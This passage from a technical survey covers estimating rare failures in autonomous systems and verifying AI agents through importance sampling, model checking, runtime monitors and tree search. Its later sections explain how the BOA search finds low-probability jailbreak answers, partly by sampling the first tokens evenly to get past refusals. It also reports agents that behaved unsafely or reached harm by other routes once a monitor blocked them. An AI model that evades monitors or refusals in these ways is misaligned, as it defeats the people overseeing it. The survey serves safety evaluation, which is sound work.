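where V is the sample variance of the weighted results. The last term depends only on the number of runs, the largest possible weight and the confidence level, so it remains even if the sample variance is zero.

The backup proposal is almost exactly such a mixture, since it forces an edit into half the jobs and leaves the other half alone, so W is 2. For 1,000 jobs at 95% confidence, the last term is 0.017. The bound is valid despite the disk failures, but it is about 40 times the true rate. Reducing that term to 0.0001 would take 172,000 jobs, more than the 30,000 clean jobs that direct sampling needs for a bound of that size. Protecting against unknown failure routes therefore cancels much of the reduction in jobs that importance sampling provides.

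Dietrich and colleagues tested their bound on a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights. Direct sampling with 100 million runs gave a failure rate of about 0.0137. With one million runs, their bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for the standard method, although the region they had marked as dangerous left out some failures. The quadrotor failed more than once in 100 runs, so the experiment doesn't test the bound on rare failures, where the last term matters far more.

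### The cross-entropy method

Testers often don't know which disturbances to make more common. The *cross-entropy method* learns this from simulations, using a measure of how close each run came to failure. Suppose an aircraft leaves the runway if a gust exceeds 4 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 1 in 32,000. The proposal is a bell curve whose centre the method can move:

1. Draw 1,000 gusts from the reference distribution, centred on 0. The strongest 10% exceed about 1.3 and average 1.8, so the centre moves to 1.8.
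2. Draw 1,000 gusts from the new curve. The strongest 10% now exceed about 3.0. Their weighted average is 3.3, so the centre moves there.
3. Draw another 1,000. About a quarter exceed 4, so the method keeps exactly these failures. Their weighted average is 4.2, which becomes the final centre.
4. Draw fresh gusts from the final curve and calculate the estimate. About 59% of them cause a failure.

The averages need weights because the shifted curve produces too many strong gusts. The cross-entropy method is named after the quantity it minimises, the average of −log q over the real distribution of failures, where q is the density of the sampling curve. For a bell curve of fixed width, the weighted average is the centre that minimises this quantity. Reaching a 10% relative standard error takes about 450 gusts from the final curve, plus the 3,000 used to find that curve. Direct sampling would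 take about 3.2 million.

Gains on realistic systems tend to be smaller. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), the method produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous driving scenarios as direct sampling and reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of 2 to 16.

The choice of curve can also hide failures. If gusts from the left and the right are equally dangerous, a single narrow bell curve can cover only one side. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer saw this happen in their study of state-dependent proposals when testing a controller that balances a pendulum while random forces push it. The pendulum can fall either way, but the cross-entropy proposal pushed it in only one direction. Over ten repetitions, the estimates were on average 54% too low, with a spread of only 5 percentage points, so repeating the test would have made the tester more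 confident in the wrong number.

The paper's method replaces the fixed curve with a neural network that takes the current state and outputs a distribution for the next disturbance, so it can push the pendulum in the direction it is already leaning. The algorithm keeps a set of trajectories and draws a new candidate for each. The candidate replaces the old trajectory with a probability that depends on the ratio of their weights, which give partial credit to trajectories that come close to failure. The algorithm then trains the network to make the current set more likely and repeats the cycle.

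The table shows the average error as a share of the true rate, with 50,000 runs per estimate.

| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Direct sampling | Cross-entropy | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

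The "true" rates come from 10 million direct runs of each system. The pendulum fell in only about 200 of those runs, so its reference rate is uncertain by about 7%, which could account for the entire 6% error. That uncertainty is far too small to explain the advantage over the other methods.

Warner and colleagues used a similar loop on the truck planner, but replaced the bell curve with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. Each round keeps the 30% of error sequences that brought the truck closest to the car. The trained model caused a collision in only about 3% of runs, but its collisions were more varied and far more likely under the stated distribution than those from adaptive stress testing. This makes it the more promising proposal for estimating a failure rate, even though it produces collisions less often.

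### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting*, also called *subset simulation*, divides a rare failure into a series of more common steps. Suppose 1 in 10 simulated encounters brings two aircraft within 2,000 metres of each other. Of those, 1 in 10 brings them within 1,000 metres, of those 1 in 10 within 500, and of those 1 in 10 within 150, which counts as a failure. The probability of failure is then

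0.1 · 0.1 · 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.0001

and the tester only ever has to estimate probabilities of about 0.1.

The tester runs 1,000 encounters and discards those that stay outside 2,000 metres, leaving about 100. To get back to 1,000, the method copies the remaining encounters and reruns each copy from the moment it crossed the threshold, with new disturbances, so every copy also comes within 2,000 metres. It then applies the next threshold. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) uses this procedure to estimate how often a self-driving car breaks traffic rules, replacing distance with a robustness value like the one in the previous section.

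Good thresholds are hard to guess in advance. Adaptive versions fix the share of runs to discard, say 90%, and set each threshold to discard that share. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) describes one that replenishes the runs by randomly changing their inputs, using Markov chain Monte Carlo.

If all the runs within a stage were independent, four stages of 3,600 runs each (14,400 in total, instead of a million) would give a relative standard error of 10%. A real test needs more runs because copies of the same encounter resemble each other.

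Splitting has no weights that can grow very large, but it can miss a way of failing. If two aircraft stay far apart until one makes a sudden turn, splitting will probably discard the encounter at the first threshold, before the turn occurs in any simulation. The estimate converges to the true value as the number of runs per stage grows, but an estimate from a single small batch may be much too low. Splitting also needs a measure of how close a run is to failure. The backup agent has no such measure, because a colleague either edits the file at the wrong moment or doesn't.

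### Learning from weaker controllers

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, deal with failures that give only a yes-or-no signal. A controller that fails once in 110,000 runs provides far too few examples to learn from. But versions of it from early in training failed much more often, and the training process had already recorded when they failed.

The team trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. They tested the approach on two simulated tasks. In one, a controller drives a car around randomly generated tracks and fails if the car hits a wall. In the other, a humanoid robot starts in a random pose and fails if it falls.

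To find a failure, the method draws many starting conditions, which takes almost no compute, and runs the controller only on the one with the highest predicted risk. If the controller does not fail, the method draws a new set.

To estimate the failure rate, the method accepts each random start with probability √f, where f is the start's predicted probability of failure, and divides each result by √f to correct for the selection. A start predicted to fail 1% of the time is accepted a tenth as often as one predicted to always fail. The square root gives the lowest variance if the predictions are right, because the same start can lead to success in one run and failure in the next.

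| Task and goal | Runs with random starts | Runs with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: find one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid: find one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving: estimate the rate within a factor of 3 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid: estimate the rate within a factor of 3 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The first two rows give the median over five controllers, and the last two are for 95% confidence. On the humanoid, the predictor made finding a failure more than 3,000 times more efficient, but estimating the failure rate only 34 times more efficient. The gain was smaller for estimation because it requires sampling all the conditions under which the controller fails, while a search can stop at the first failure.

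The savings in time were smaller but still large. Random testing took an expected 77 hours to find a humanoid failure, while the predictor took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training. A simpler method, replaying the starts that had caused failures during training, took about 10,000 runs to find a failure in the median humanoid controller. It found none in one humanoid controller, because that controller had learned to handle those particular starts without becoming safe in general.

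This method assumes that later controllers fail in similar places to earlier ones. The predictor only has to identify which starts are riskier than others, not how often the final controller fails, because multiplying every prediction by the same factor changes neither the search nor the estimate. If training removes the old weaknesses and creates a new one elsewhere, the predictor will steer tests away from the new weakness, and with a limited number of runs the estimate will usually be too low.

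Uesato and colleagues suggest running direct sampling alongside the guided method and using the direct estimate if direct sampling finds several failures. This at most doubles the work, but it helps only if the failures that the guided method misses are common enough for direct sampling to find.

### Traffic that tests self-driving cars

Researchers have used importance sampling on automated cars since at least 2016, when *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* applied it to a single car changing lanes. The method is harder to apply to a whole stream of traffic, because many vehicles make a new decision every fraction of a second.

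*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) starts from a model of ordinary traffic based on recordings of real drivers. A neural network learns when one of the surrounding vehicles should do something dangerous, such as cutting in, and with what probability. At all other times, the vehicles drive normally. Only the dangerous manoeuvres change the weight of a run, which prevents the weights from multiplying out of control over thousands of steps.

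Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of this task, in which the network only had to cause crashes. Almost every moment on a road is uneventful and adds only noise to training. The "dense" method removes the moments when no crash is near and links the remaining ones. In the simpler task, it discarded 99.3% of the steps. For the estimation task, the reward penalises crashes that have large weights, because they add the most to the variance.

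In the basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed in about 1 in 6.3 million runs in ordinary traffic and about 1 in 310 with the trained traffic. After weighting, the crash rates, mix of crash types and impact speeds agreed between the two. The evidence for this importance sampling estimate is unusually good because Feng and colleagues checked it against 234 million tests in ordinary traffic.

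The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

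On the test tracks, a real Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware responded to virtual vehicles that a computer added to its surroundings.

The first row also shows how unequal weights reduce the benefit. Crashes became 20,000 times more common, but the number of tests fell only by a factor of about 2,100. The 91,000 tests contain about 290 crashes, but these give the same precision as 30 crashes in ordinary traffic, so their effective sample size is about 30.

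In an earlier design, the network learned from runs it had generated itself. Crashes became more frequent during training, but tests in the resulting traffic underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed policy. A tester who compared the two versions only by their number of crashes would have chosen the less accurate one.

Some of the same researchers now propose the method as part of an independent safety test for self-driving cars, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. In *Part II* (2026), they report that the software Autoware.Universe crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The method is hardly needed at that crash rate, since 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving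 would contain about 30 crashes, but it saves more simulation as the software improves and crashes become rarer.

### Errors in the reference distribution

Every weight contains p, so an error in the reference distribution carries over to the estimate. If real drivers make a certain dangerous cut-in twice as often as the traffic model assumes, the estimated rate of the crashes it causes will be half the real rate, and extra runs won't correct it. Such manoeuvres are rare in the recordings too, so the weights depend on the part of the model supported by the least data. Feng and colleagues varied only the road layout and the surrounding vehicles, so their crash rates don't cover bad weather.

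Testers can correct p later without repeating the runs. If the company with the backup agent learns that colleagues edit files at the wrong moment in 2 jobs out of 10,000 rather than 1, it doubles the weight of each failing job from 0.0002 to 0.0004, which doubles the estimated failure rate.

Where data are missing, researchers can also use a deliberately pessimistic distribution. Warner and colleagues assumed that the truck's sensors had the largest errors a safety specification would permit, rather than measuring the errors. They reasoned that a truck whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe as in their simulations.

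## Model checking of language model policies and tool-use workflows

Language models are far too large for the solvers that check neural-network controllers, and agents have too many possible action sequences to test one by one. Ten tools over twenty steps give 10²⁰ possible sequences of calls, which would take about 3,000 years to check at a billion per second. This count excludes what the agent writes into each call, such as a file name or the text of an email. It also excludes the agent's memory. The next action can depend on anything in the conversation so far, so two runs with identical files and servers may still be in different states.

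Researchers shrink the model-checking problem by giving the language model a tiny task and no memory, limiting its output to a few likely words, or checking the rules and tools around the model instead of the model.

### Markov chains and PCTL

Much of this work uses *probabilistic model checking*, which calculates the probability of a failure without sampling runs. It needs a *Markov chain*, a set of states where the probability of moving to each next state depends only on the current one.

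Suppose the archive holds a current backup of a file. Each minute, the backup agent deletes the original with probability 0.1, and a colleague edits it with probability 0.00001. After an edit the loss is certain, because the agent will delete the file sooner or later. If x is the probability of a loss, starting from a current backup, then

x = 0.1 · 0 + 0.00001 · 1 + 0.89999 · x

The three terms stand for a deletion, an edit and a minute in which nothing happens. Solving for x gives 0.00001 / 0.10001, or about 1 in 10,000. A model checker sets up one such equation for every state and solves them together. The answer is exact apart from small numerical errors, however rare the failure.

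Testers write the property in *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL), which sets a limit on the probability of an event. F means "eventually" and U means "until":

- P≤0.001(F lost) requires that at most 1 run in 1,000 ever reaches the state "lost".
- P≥0.99(¬lost U archived) requires that at least 99% of runs reach "archived" without passing through "lost" on the way.

The chain has to describe the agent and its environment together. Testers usually start with a *Markov decision process*, which gives the probability of each possible next state for each action the agent could take. A policy that picks one action in every state turns the decision process into a Markov chain.

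The open-source model checker Storm can analyse both. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) demonstrate it on a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. A small version has 90 states and the full game about 22,500. They warn that building the model may never finish if it contains a counter, list or anything else that can grow without limit. An agent's conversation is a list that can grow in this way.

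### One question per state

In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) extended COOL-MC, a tool that connects learned policies to Storm, to handle language models. Starting from the initial state, the tool describes the state in a short prompt, requests one action from the language model and adds to the state space only the states that this action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The prompts contain no record of earlier moves, so one query per state is enough. With a fixed random seed, the language model gives the same output for the same prompt every time.

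In the Frozen Lake task, a player crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice from the top left corner to a frisbee at the bottom right. Four cells are holes. The player moves in the chosen direction about one third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. The other two tasks involve a taxi that should not run out of fuel and a trader who should not go bankrupt. The table shows the probability of failure that Storm calculated for five language models and for small networks trained by reinforcement learning.

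| Policy | Falls into the water | Runs out of fuel | Goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 | 0 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 0.96 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

In the frozen-lake task, four of the language models almost always drown. The trained network drowns with probability 0.18, which is about as low as possible for a policy that aims for the frisbee. Gross (2026) later calculated, in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, that the best possible policy reaches the frisbee with probability 0.822.

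Mistral's zero is even lower, but its Markov chain has only 4 states and 10 transitions (possible steps between states), while the other language models' chains have 17 states. Those numbers fit a policy of always moving up. The player starts in the top row, where the edge of the grid blocks upward moves, so on each turn it stays in place or slips sideways. The two corner cells each have two possible next cells and the two middle cells each have three, for a total of 10 transitions. The top row has no holes, so the player never falls into the water, but it never gets the frisbee either. Working through the other moves shows that no other policy visits just four cells without any risk of drowning.

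The result is correct for the property that Gross and colleagues checked, but that property did not include reaching the frisbee. The query P(¬water U frisbee), the probability of reaching the frisbee without first entering the water, would also have returned 0 for Mistral, and there a 0 means failure. The trading results may have the same problem, since a trader who never buys anything can't go bankrupt. Gemma 3n and Mistral each reached 48 states in that task, compared with 130 for the trained network, so perhaps neither bought anything.

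Each probability in the table is exact for one seed, one prompt and one way of reading the answers. Another seed could produce a different policy. Including the model's randomness would require the probabilities of its possible answers, which Ollama, the software that ran the models, did not provide. In the taxi task, two of DeepSeek-R1's answers were not valid actions, so its perfect score may be partly due to the fallback that COOL-MC uses for invalid answers.

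The models were also small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so their poor results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. Running time could be a more lasting problem. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, took more than four hours to process the 17 states of Frozen Lake.

### Networks written by a language model

Gross's later work avoids this problem by having the language model write a complete policy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro chose every weight of a small neural network, without any training, and COOL-MC and Storm then checked the network. In all 18 runs, on Frozen Lake, a trading task and a taxi task with two jobs, the network achieved the highest possible probability of success before the language model had received any feedback from Storm.

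Another run shows why it is useful to check the closed loop. The taxi had to finish two jobs without carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel, and the first network always managed this. The language model then received a list of states in which the network's choice was not optimal and revised the weights. The share of states with an optimal choice rose from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the new network met the fuel requirement with probability 0. Evidently, its few remaining mistakes were on the route the taxi actually takes, while most of the earlier ones were in states the taxi never reached. Storm detected the problem, and one more revision fixed it.

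These proofs apply to the finished network, with fixed weights. They don't cover the language model that wrote it, or even the same network on a slightly different task. When Gross gave the six taxi networks a third job, two of them never completed it.

### Checking the next few words

An alternative is to keep the model's randomness and limit the length of its text. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, build a Markov chain in which each state is a possible text. Their tool, LLMChecker, starts from a given opening and works as follows:

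1. It ranks the possible next tokens by probability.
2. It keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a limit α, or until it has k tokens.
3. It assigns the remaining probability to a single end state, which stands for every other continuation.
4. It repeats these steps for each text it has kept, up to a length of L tokens.

A separate program scores each text, for example by looking for male or female terms, and Storm calculates the probability of reaching a given score. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token texts. Keeping at most 15 tokens per step reduces this to at most 759,375.

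After the opening "The player won because", Mistral 7B produced a male term within five tokens with probability 0.0365 and a female one with probability 0.003. The check used α = 0.8 and k = 15. For the male terms alone, the chain had about 255,000 states and took 13 hours to build and check.

The pruning can exclude much more probability than the check finds. If each step keeps exactly 80% of the probability, five steps keep 0.8⁵, or 33%. The other 67% goes to the end state, where the text is not scored. The 0.0365 is therefore only a lower bound, and in this case the true probability could be as high as 0.71. Gross and colleagues report only the lower bound, but a second query could give the exact probability of reaching the end state, and adding that to the first result would give a valid upper bound.

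In a test on Gemma 2B with texts of two tokens and α = 0.9, raising k from 9 to 32,000 increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637 and the probability of a male term from 0.004 to 0.005. So setting k to 9 had missed about a fifth of that probability.

The loss is likely to be worse for rare failures. A model that begins a harmful command once in 10,000 attempts will usually do so with a low-ranked token, which LLMChecker discards at the first step. A result of 0 then means only that the failure does not occur in the most likely texts. A search that deliberately follows unlikely branches has a better chance of finding the failure.

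### Checking the rules for tool calls

The rules an agent should follow are often in a manual written for people. A language model can translate them into formulas, but its translations are unreliable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language had the right meaning.

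Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, therefore have GPT-5.4 translate the same passage twice, in two different forms, and use an SMT solver to look for disagreements. In their main example, employees request computer equipment, which the agent should take from the warehouse if it is in stock and order otherwise. One translation is a list of checks for a particular request, such as "the agent looks at the inventory before it assigns a warehouse picker". The other is a model of the whole workflow, with the conditions and effects of each tool. For each step i, it contains formulas like this:

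(toolᵢ = assign picker) → (in_stockᵢ ∧ picker_assignedᵢ₊₁)

The arrow means "implies". The agent may assign a picker only if the item is in stock, and afterwards the request has a picker. This is bounded model checking with tool calls as steps, up to a limit of 16 calls. The solver searches for two kinds of sequence:

- **It passes every check but breaks a condition in the workflow model.** The checks are probably too weak, or the model is too strict.
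- **The workflow model allows it, but it fails exactly one check.** That check is probably too strict, or the model is too permissive.

Suppose the manual forbids ordering a monitor that is in stock, but the checks omit this rule. The solver returns a sequence in which the agent looks at the inventory, finds the monitor and orders another one. A language model then decides which translation to correct, and the solver searches again. If the translations still disagree after five rounds, a person has to resolve the conflict.

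The final benchmark includes 285 of the 703 test cases that MANTRA generated from six manuals. The same language model wrote both translations, so they could share a misreading, which the solver cannot detect. Anand and colleagues read all the cases that had passed automatically and found no mistake shared by both translations. They removed 12 cases for technical reasons, such as a check that required one exact wording.

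When the solver finds no more conflicts, the two translations are consistent in these respects for sequences of up to 16 calls. The proof concerns only the rules, and no agent has run at this point. Anand and colleagues then used the benchmark to test six models, with five runs per task. These were ordinary tests with better grading, and none of the models followed the procedures very reliably. Of the 10,895 failed checks, 76% involved a required call that the agent didn't make.

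### Markov chains learned from logs

A tester can model a particular agent by learning a Markov chain from records of its runs. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this for household robots and self-driving cars. One of its rules is that a robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. For this rule, it describes each moment of a run by the answers to three yes-or-no questions: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for ten minutes. The chain therefore has at most eight states.

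ProbGuard estimates transition probabilities by counting steps in the logs. Of the 184 steps from "stove off, robot in the kitchen", 31 led to the stove being on, a probability of 16.85%. ProbGuard also adds 1 to the count of every transition that could physically happen, so that a transition missing from the logs is not treated as impossible. A model checker then calculates the probability of staying safe from each state. While the robot is working, ProbGuard looks up the robot's current state and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold.

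A statistical bound gives the number of runs needed for a reliable chain. To be 95% confident that the calculated probability is within 0.1 of the true one, the household tasks would need between 530 and 100,000 runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30, and they state that they aimed to test the monitor, not to certify the chain. For driving, the bound requires an impractical number of runs, because a car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time and a tiny error in the probability of leaving it can greatly change the result over a long run. A weaker guarantee, which treats any transition missing from the logs as impossible, requires 185 to 1,016 runs, still far more than 30.

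Even a chain that met the bound would be too coarse for rare failures, because an error of 0.1 is a thousand times the backup agent's entire failure rate. With only 30 runs, the estimate would depend mostly on the extra counts. For example, if the logs contain 30 steps from "current backup", none of them an edit, and there are three possible next states, ProbGuard gives an edit a probability of 1/33, which is about 3,000 times too high.

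The bound also requires the abstract state to contain everything relevant to the future. Suppose someone builds the backup agent's chain from its notes, with a "backup noted" state that doesn't record whether edits followed. The risk of a loss from that state averages 1 in 10,000. Right after an edit, a loss is nearly certain, but the chain still gives 1 in 10,000, so the monitor raises no alarm. Collecting more logs would not fix this, because it would only make the estimate of the average more precise.

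ProbGuard can be useful as a warning system even without a proof. In the household tests, the robot behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4% of its tasks. Adding a warning to its prompt reduced unsafe behaviour to 14.1% and task completion to 47.7%. Stopping the robot at the same threshold instead reduced unsafe behaviour to 2.6% and task completion to 10.4%.

The driving results depend heavily on the monitor's threshold. The longest warning came 38.7 seconds before a collision, but at that threshold the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run. At the threshold with no false alarms, warnings came between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds before a collision.

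### Blocking forbidden calls at run time

A search looks for bad sequences before anyone uses the agent. *Runtime enforcement* checks each tool call when the agent proposes it, using the history of the run, and blocks the call if it would break a rule. It doesn't have to predict what the model will do, so the size of the model doesn't matter. But it doesn't estimate how often the agent would misbehave, and it doesn't protect against dangers the rules don't cover.

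*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) presents Agent-C, which uses an SMT solver to check each tool call against encoded rules. For example, a rule may allow a customer service agent to open an order only after it has identified the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such rules in 100% of cases, up from 77.4%, and GPT-5 went from 83.7% to 100%. The perfect scores are expected because the system blocks every call that breaks an encoded rule.

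Before each deletion by the backup agent, the rule would compare the copy's date with the date of the file's last edit. This is the repair that k-induction proved safe for runs of any length. In the proof, the agent can request anything at any time, so the result holds for every language model, as long as all deletions and edits go through the check.

However, blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that an agent completes its task safely. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Kamath and colleagues, by contrast, found that the share of tasks completed within the rules rose with Agent-C, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. One likely reason for the difference is that Agent-C returns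 feedback and lets the model try again. The low completion rate also comes from a single study, which Dantas and colleagues call for others to repeat.

The MANTRA group has since built a monitor that also suggests what the agent should do next (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026, *MENTOR*). *MENTOR* counts a task as a success only if the agent follows the manual in all five runs. On retail tasks, the monitor raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 21% to 40% but Claude Haiku 4.5's only from 23% to 26%. These scores are far below Agent-C's 100%, partly because the agent also has to finish the task and partly because a language model translated the manual into rules, with no guarantee that it did so correctly.

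Some rules depend on a judgement that software can't make with certainty, such as whether a message contains confidential information. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, give the example of two messages that a detector rates as confidential with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25. A monitor that blocks only messages rated above 0.5 lets both through. If the two judgements are independent, the probability that at least one message is confidential is 1 − 0.55 · 0.75, or about 0.59. Without that assumption, it could be as high as 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. Their monitor calculates upper bounds for whole sequences of tool calls without assuming independence, so it can allow an action only if the total risk stays below a limit. The bounds are valid only if the detector's measured error rates still apply when an attacker chooses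 the text, which Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume but do not test.

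## Tree search over what a language model agent could do

A monitor that blocks forbidden tool calls doesn't show what the agent would have done without it. Repeated test runs do show this, but most of them follow the same few likely paths. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its possible answers form a tree. An agent's possible runs also form a tree, which includes the results of tool calls. Tree search can follow branches that ordinary runs would almost never take.

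### From next tokens to possible runs

Each node in the tree is the text so far, and each branch adds one token. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the whole text. The *decoder* is the procedure that picks the next token. A *greedy* decoder always picks the most likely token, so it produces a single path. Deployed agents usually pick at random from a restricted set. *Top-k* decoding allows only the k most likely tokens, and *top-p* decoding adds tokens in order of likelihood until their probabilities add up to p.

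When an agent calls a tool, the result joins the text and the model continues from there. Suppose a newer version of the backup agent usually compares the copy with the original before it deletes anything. In a test with an outdated backup, it makes this comparison with probability 0.97 and otherwise deletes the file at once. When it sees that the copy is too old, it makes a new one with probability 0.99 and otherwise deletes the file anyway. That gives three possible runs:

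| Run | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Compare, make a new backup, delete | 0.9603 | safe |
| Delete without comparing | 0.03 | violation |
| Compare, delete anyway | 0.0097 | violation |

The agent breaks the rule in about 4% of runs, but a greedy decoder produces only the first run, so a greedy test passes every time.

### Searching for a single harmful answer

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, built a search called BOA for single answers. Given a harmful request, BOA looks for a *jailbreak*, here meaning an answer that complies with the request, and accepts only answers above a minimum probability. A fixed minimum wouldn't work, because longer texts are always less likely. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a 100-token answer has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, however ordinary it is. BOA therefore uses a threshold that depends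 on the length n:

τ(n) = ε · L(n)

L(n) is the average probability of the first n tokens of an answer the model generates normally. The tester chooses the *likelihood budget* ε, which sets how much less likely a jailbreak may be than a typical answer.

Most of the experiments used ε = 10⁻⁴, which Lin, Suri and colleagues equate with jailbreaks that appear about once in 10,000 generations. This is wrong, because the threshold is relative to an already tiny number. In the example with 0.8 per token, a 100-token answer at the threshold has a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The threshold also applies to each wording separately, and if a model has many wordings for the same jailbreak, together they could be far more common than any one of them.

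BOA starts by drawing ten ordinary answers, since some requests produce a jailbreak without any search. If none of the ten is a jailbreak, it searches the tree token by token. For each partial answer, it generates ten continuations of up to 200 tokens, and a small language model rates how fully each one carries out the request. BOA then extends the partial answer with the best average rating. Refusals usually begin within the first few words, so for the first 20 tokens BOA chooses evenly among all permitted tokens instead of favouring the likely ones.

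The tests used 128 harmful requests, with ten minutes for each. On Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found jailbreaks for 31 of them, compared with 15 for ordinary sampling that processed the same number of tokens. On Llama 3.1 70B, the counts were 17 and 14. Changing the decoder made a much larger difference. With top-k decoding, BOA found jailbreaks for more than 90% of the requests on the 8B model, even at k = 5. When a model is almost certain to refuse, top-p decoding may leave only the refusal, while top-k always leaves some alternatives.

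If BOA finds nothing, it has either checked every path above the threshold or run out of time. On the 8B model, it ran out of time for 89 of the 128 requests and completed the search for only 8. On the 70B model, it completed the search for 58. The 70B model's trees were smaller because it had fewer plausible tokens at each step and its refusals averaged only about 12 tokens.

### How BOA searches an agent's runs

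*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) extended BOA to agents. The single-turn search reached a depth of only about 20, and one turn of an agent can take hundreds of tokens, so the search would run out of time before the agent called any tools.

The new version therefore adds four tokens at a time, a *chunk*, and consults the judge only between chunks. Within a turn, it works as follows:

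1. It takes a partial output from a queue and generates up to ten different next chunks.
2. It drops chunks whose path has become too unlikely.
3. It estimates how safe each remaining chunk is by generating five continuations of up to 100 tokens and passing them to the judge.
4. It returns the chunks to the queue. Near the start of a turn, the queue favours variety. Further down, it favours the branches most likely to lead to unsafe behaviour.

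After exploring a turn, BOA samples some of the completed outputs, carries out their tool calls and starts a new tree from each result. It handles these trees in breadth-first order, looking at all the continuations after one turn before going on to the next, so it doesn't spend all its time on a single conversation.

The result is a *safety score*. If T is the set of all runs above the threshold, the score is

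S = (total probability of the safe runs in T) / (total probability of all runs in T)

For the backup agent, the average probability of a run is 0.9603² + 0.03² + 0.0097², or about 0.92. With ε = 0.02, and ignoring differences in length, the threshold is about 0.018. The third run's probability is below the threshold, so the run is excluded and the score is 0.9603 / 0.9903, or 0.970. The agent's true chance of a safe run is 0.960.

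BOA can't list all the runs in T, so it estimates the score from the bottom of the tree upwards. A completed run's score is the judge's verdict. If the search has to stop partway through a run, BOA generates several random continuations and averages their verdicts. Every other node's score is the average of its branches' scores, weighted by their probabilities.

### Results on four open models

The experiment used tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of situations in which an agent with tools could cause harm. Lin, Suri and colleagues ran four models on the benchmark with greedy decoding, then selected 72 prompts: some on which all four models had behaved safely, some on which all four had failed and some with mixed results. They describe choosing six prompts from each of eight risk categories, which would give 48, so the exact mix is unclear. Each prompt had a limit of 600 seconds.

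The highest mean safety scores were 0.53 for Qwen2.5 32B and 0.52 for Llama-3.1 70B. These scores depend heavily on the prompts, which were deliberately chosen to include some that every model fails. A more informative result is that Llama-3.1 70B scored 0.88 on the prompts where all the greedy runs were safe, so about 12% of what BOA measured was unsafe even though the usual test had found no problem. On the mixed prompts, Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.55 and Llama-3.1 8B only 0.18.

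All four models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. BOA also requires the probability of each token, so it can be used only on open models or by developers testing their own models.

The agent experiment compared BOA only with a single greedy run per prompt, so it doesn't test the paper's claim that BOA also finds behaviour that sampled evaluations miss. If each run had a 12% chance of being unsafe, ten ordinary runs would include at least one unsafe run 72% of the time. The single-turn experiments did compare BOA fairly with sampling, and its advantage there ranged from large to slight.

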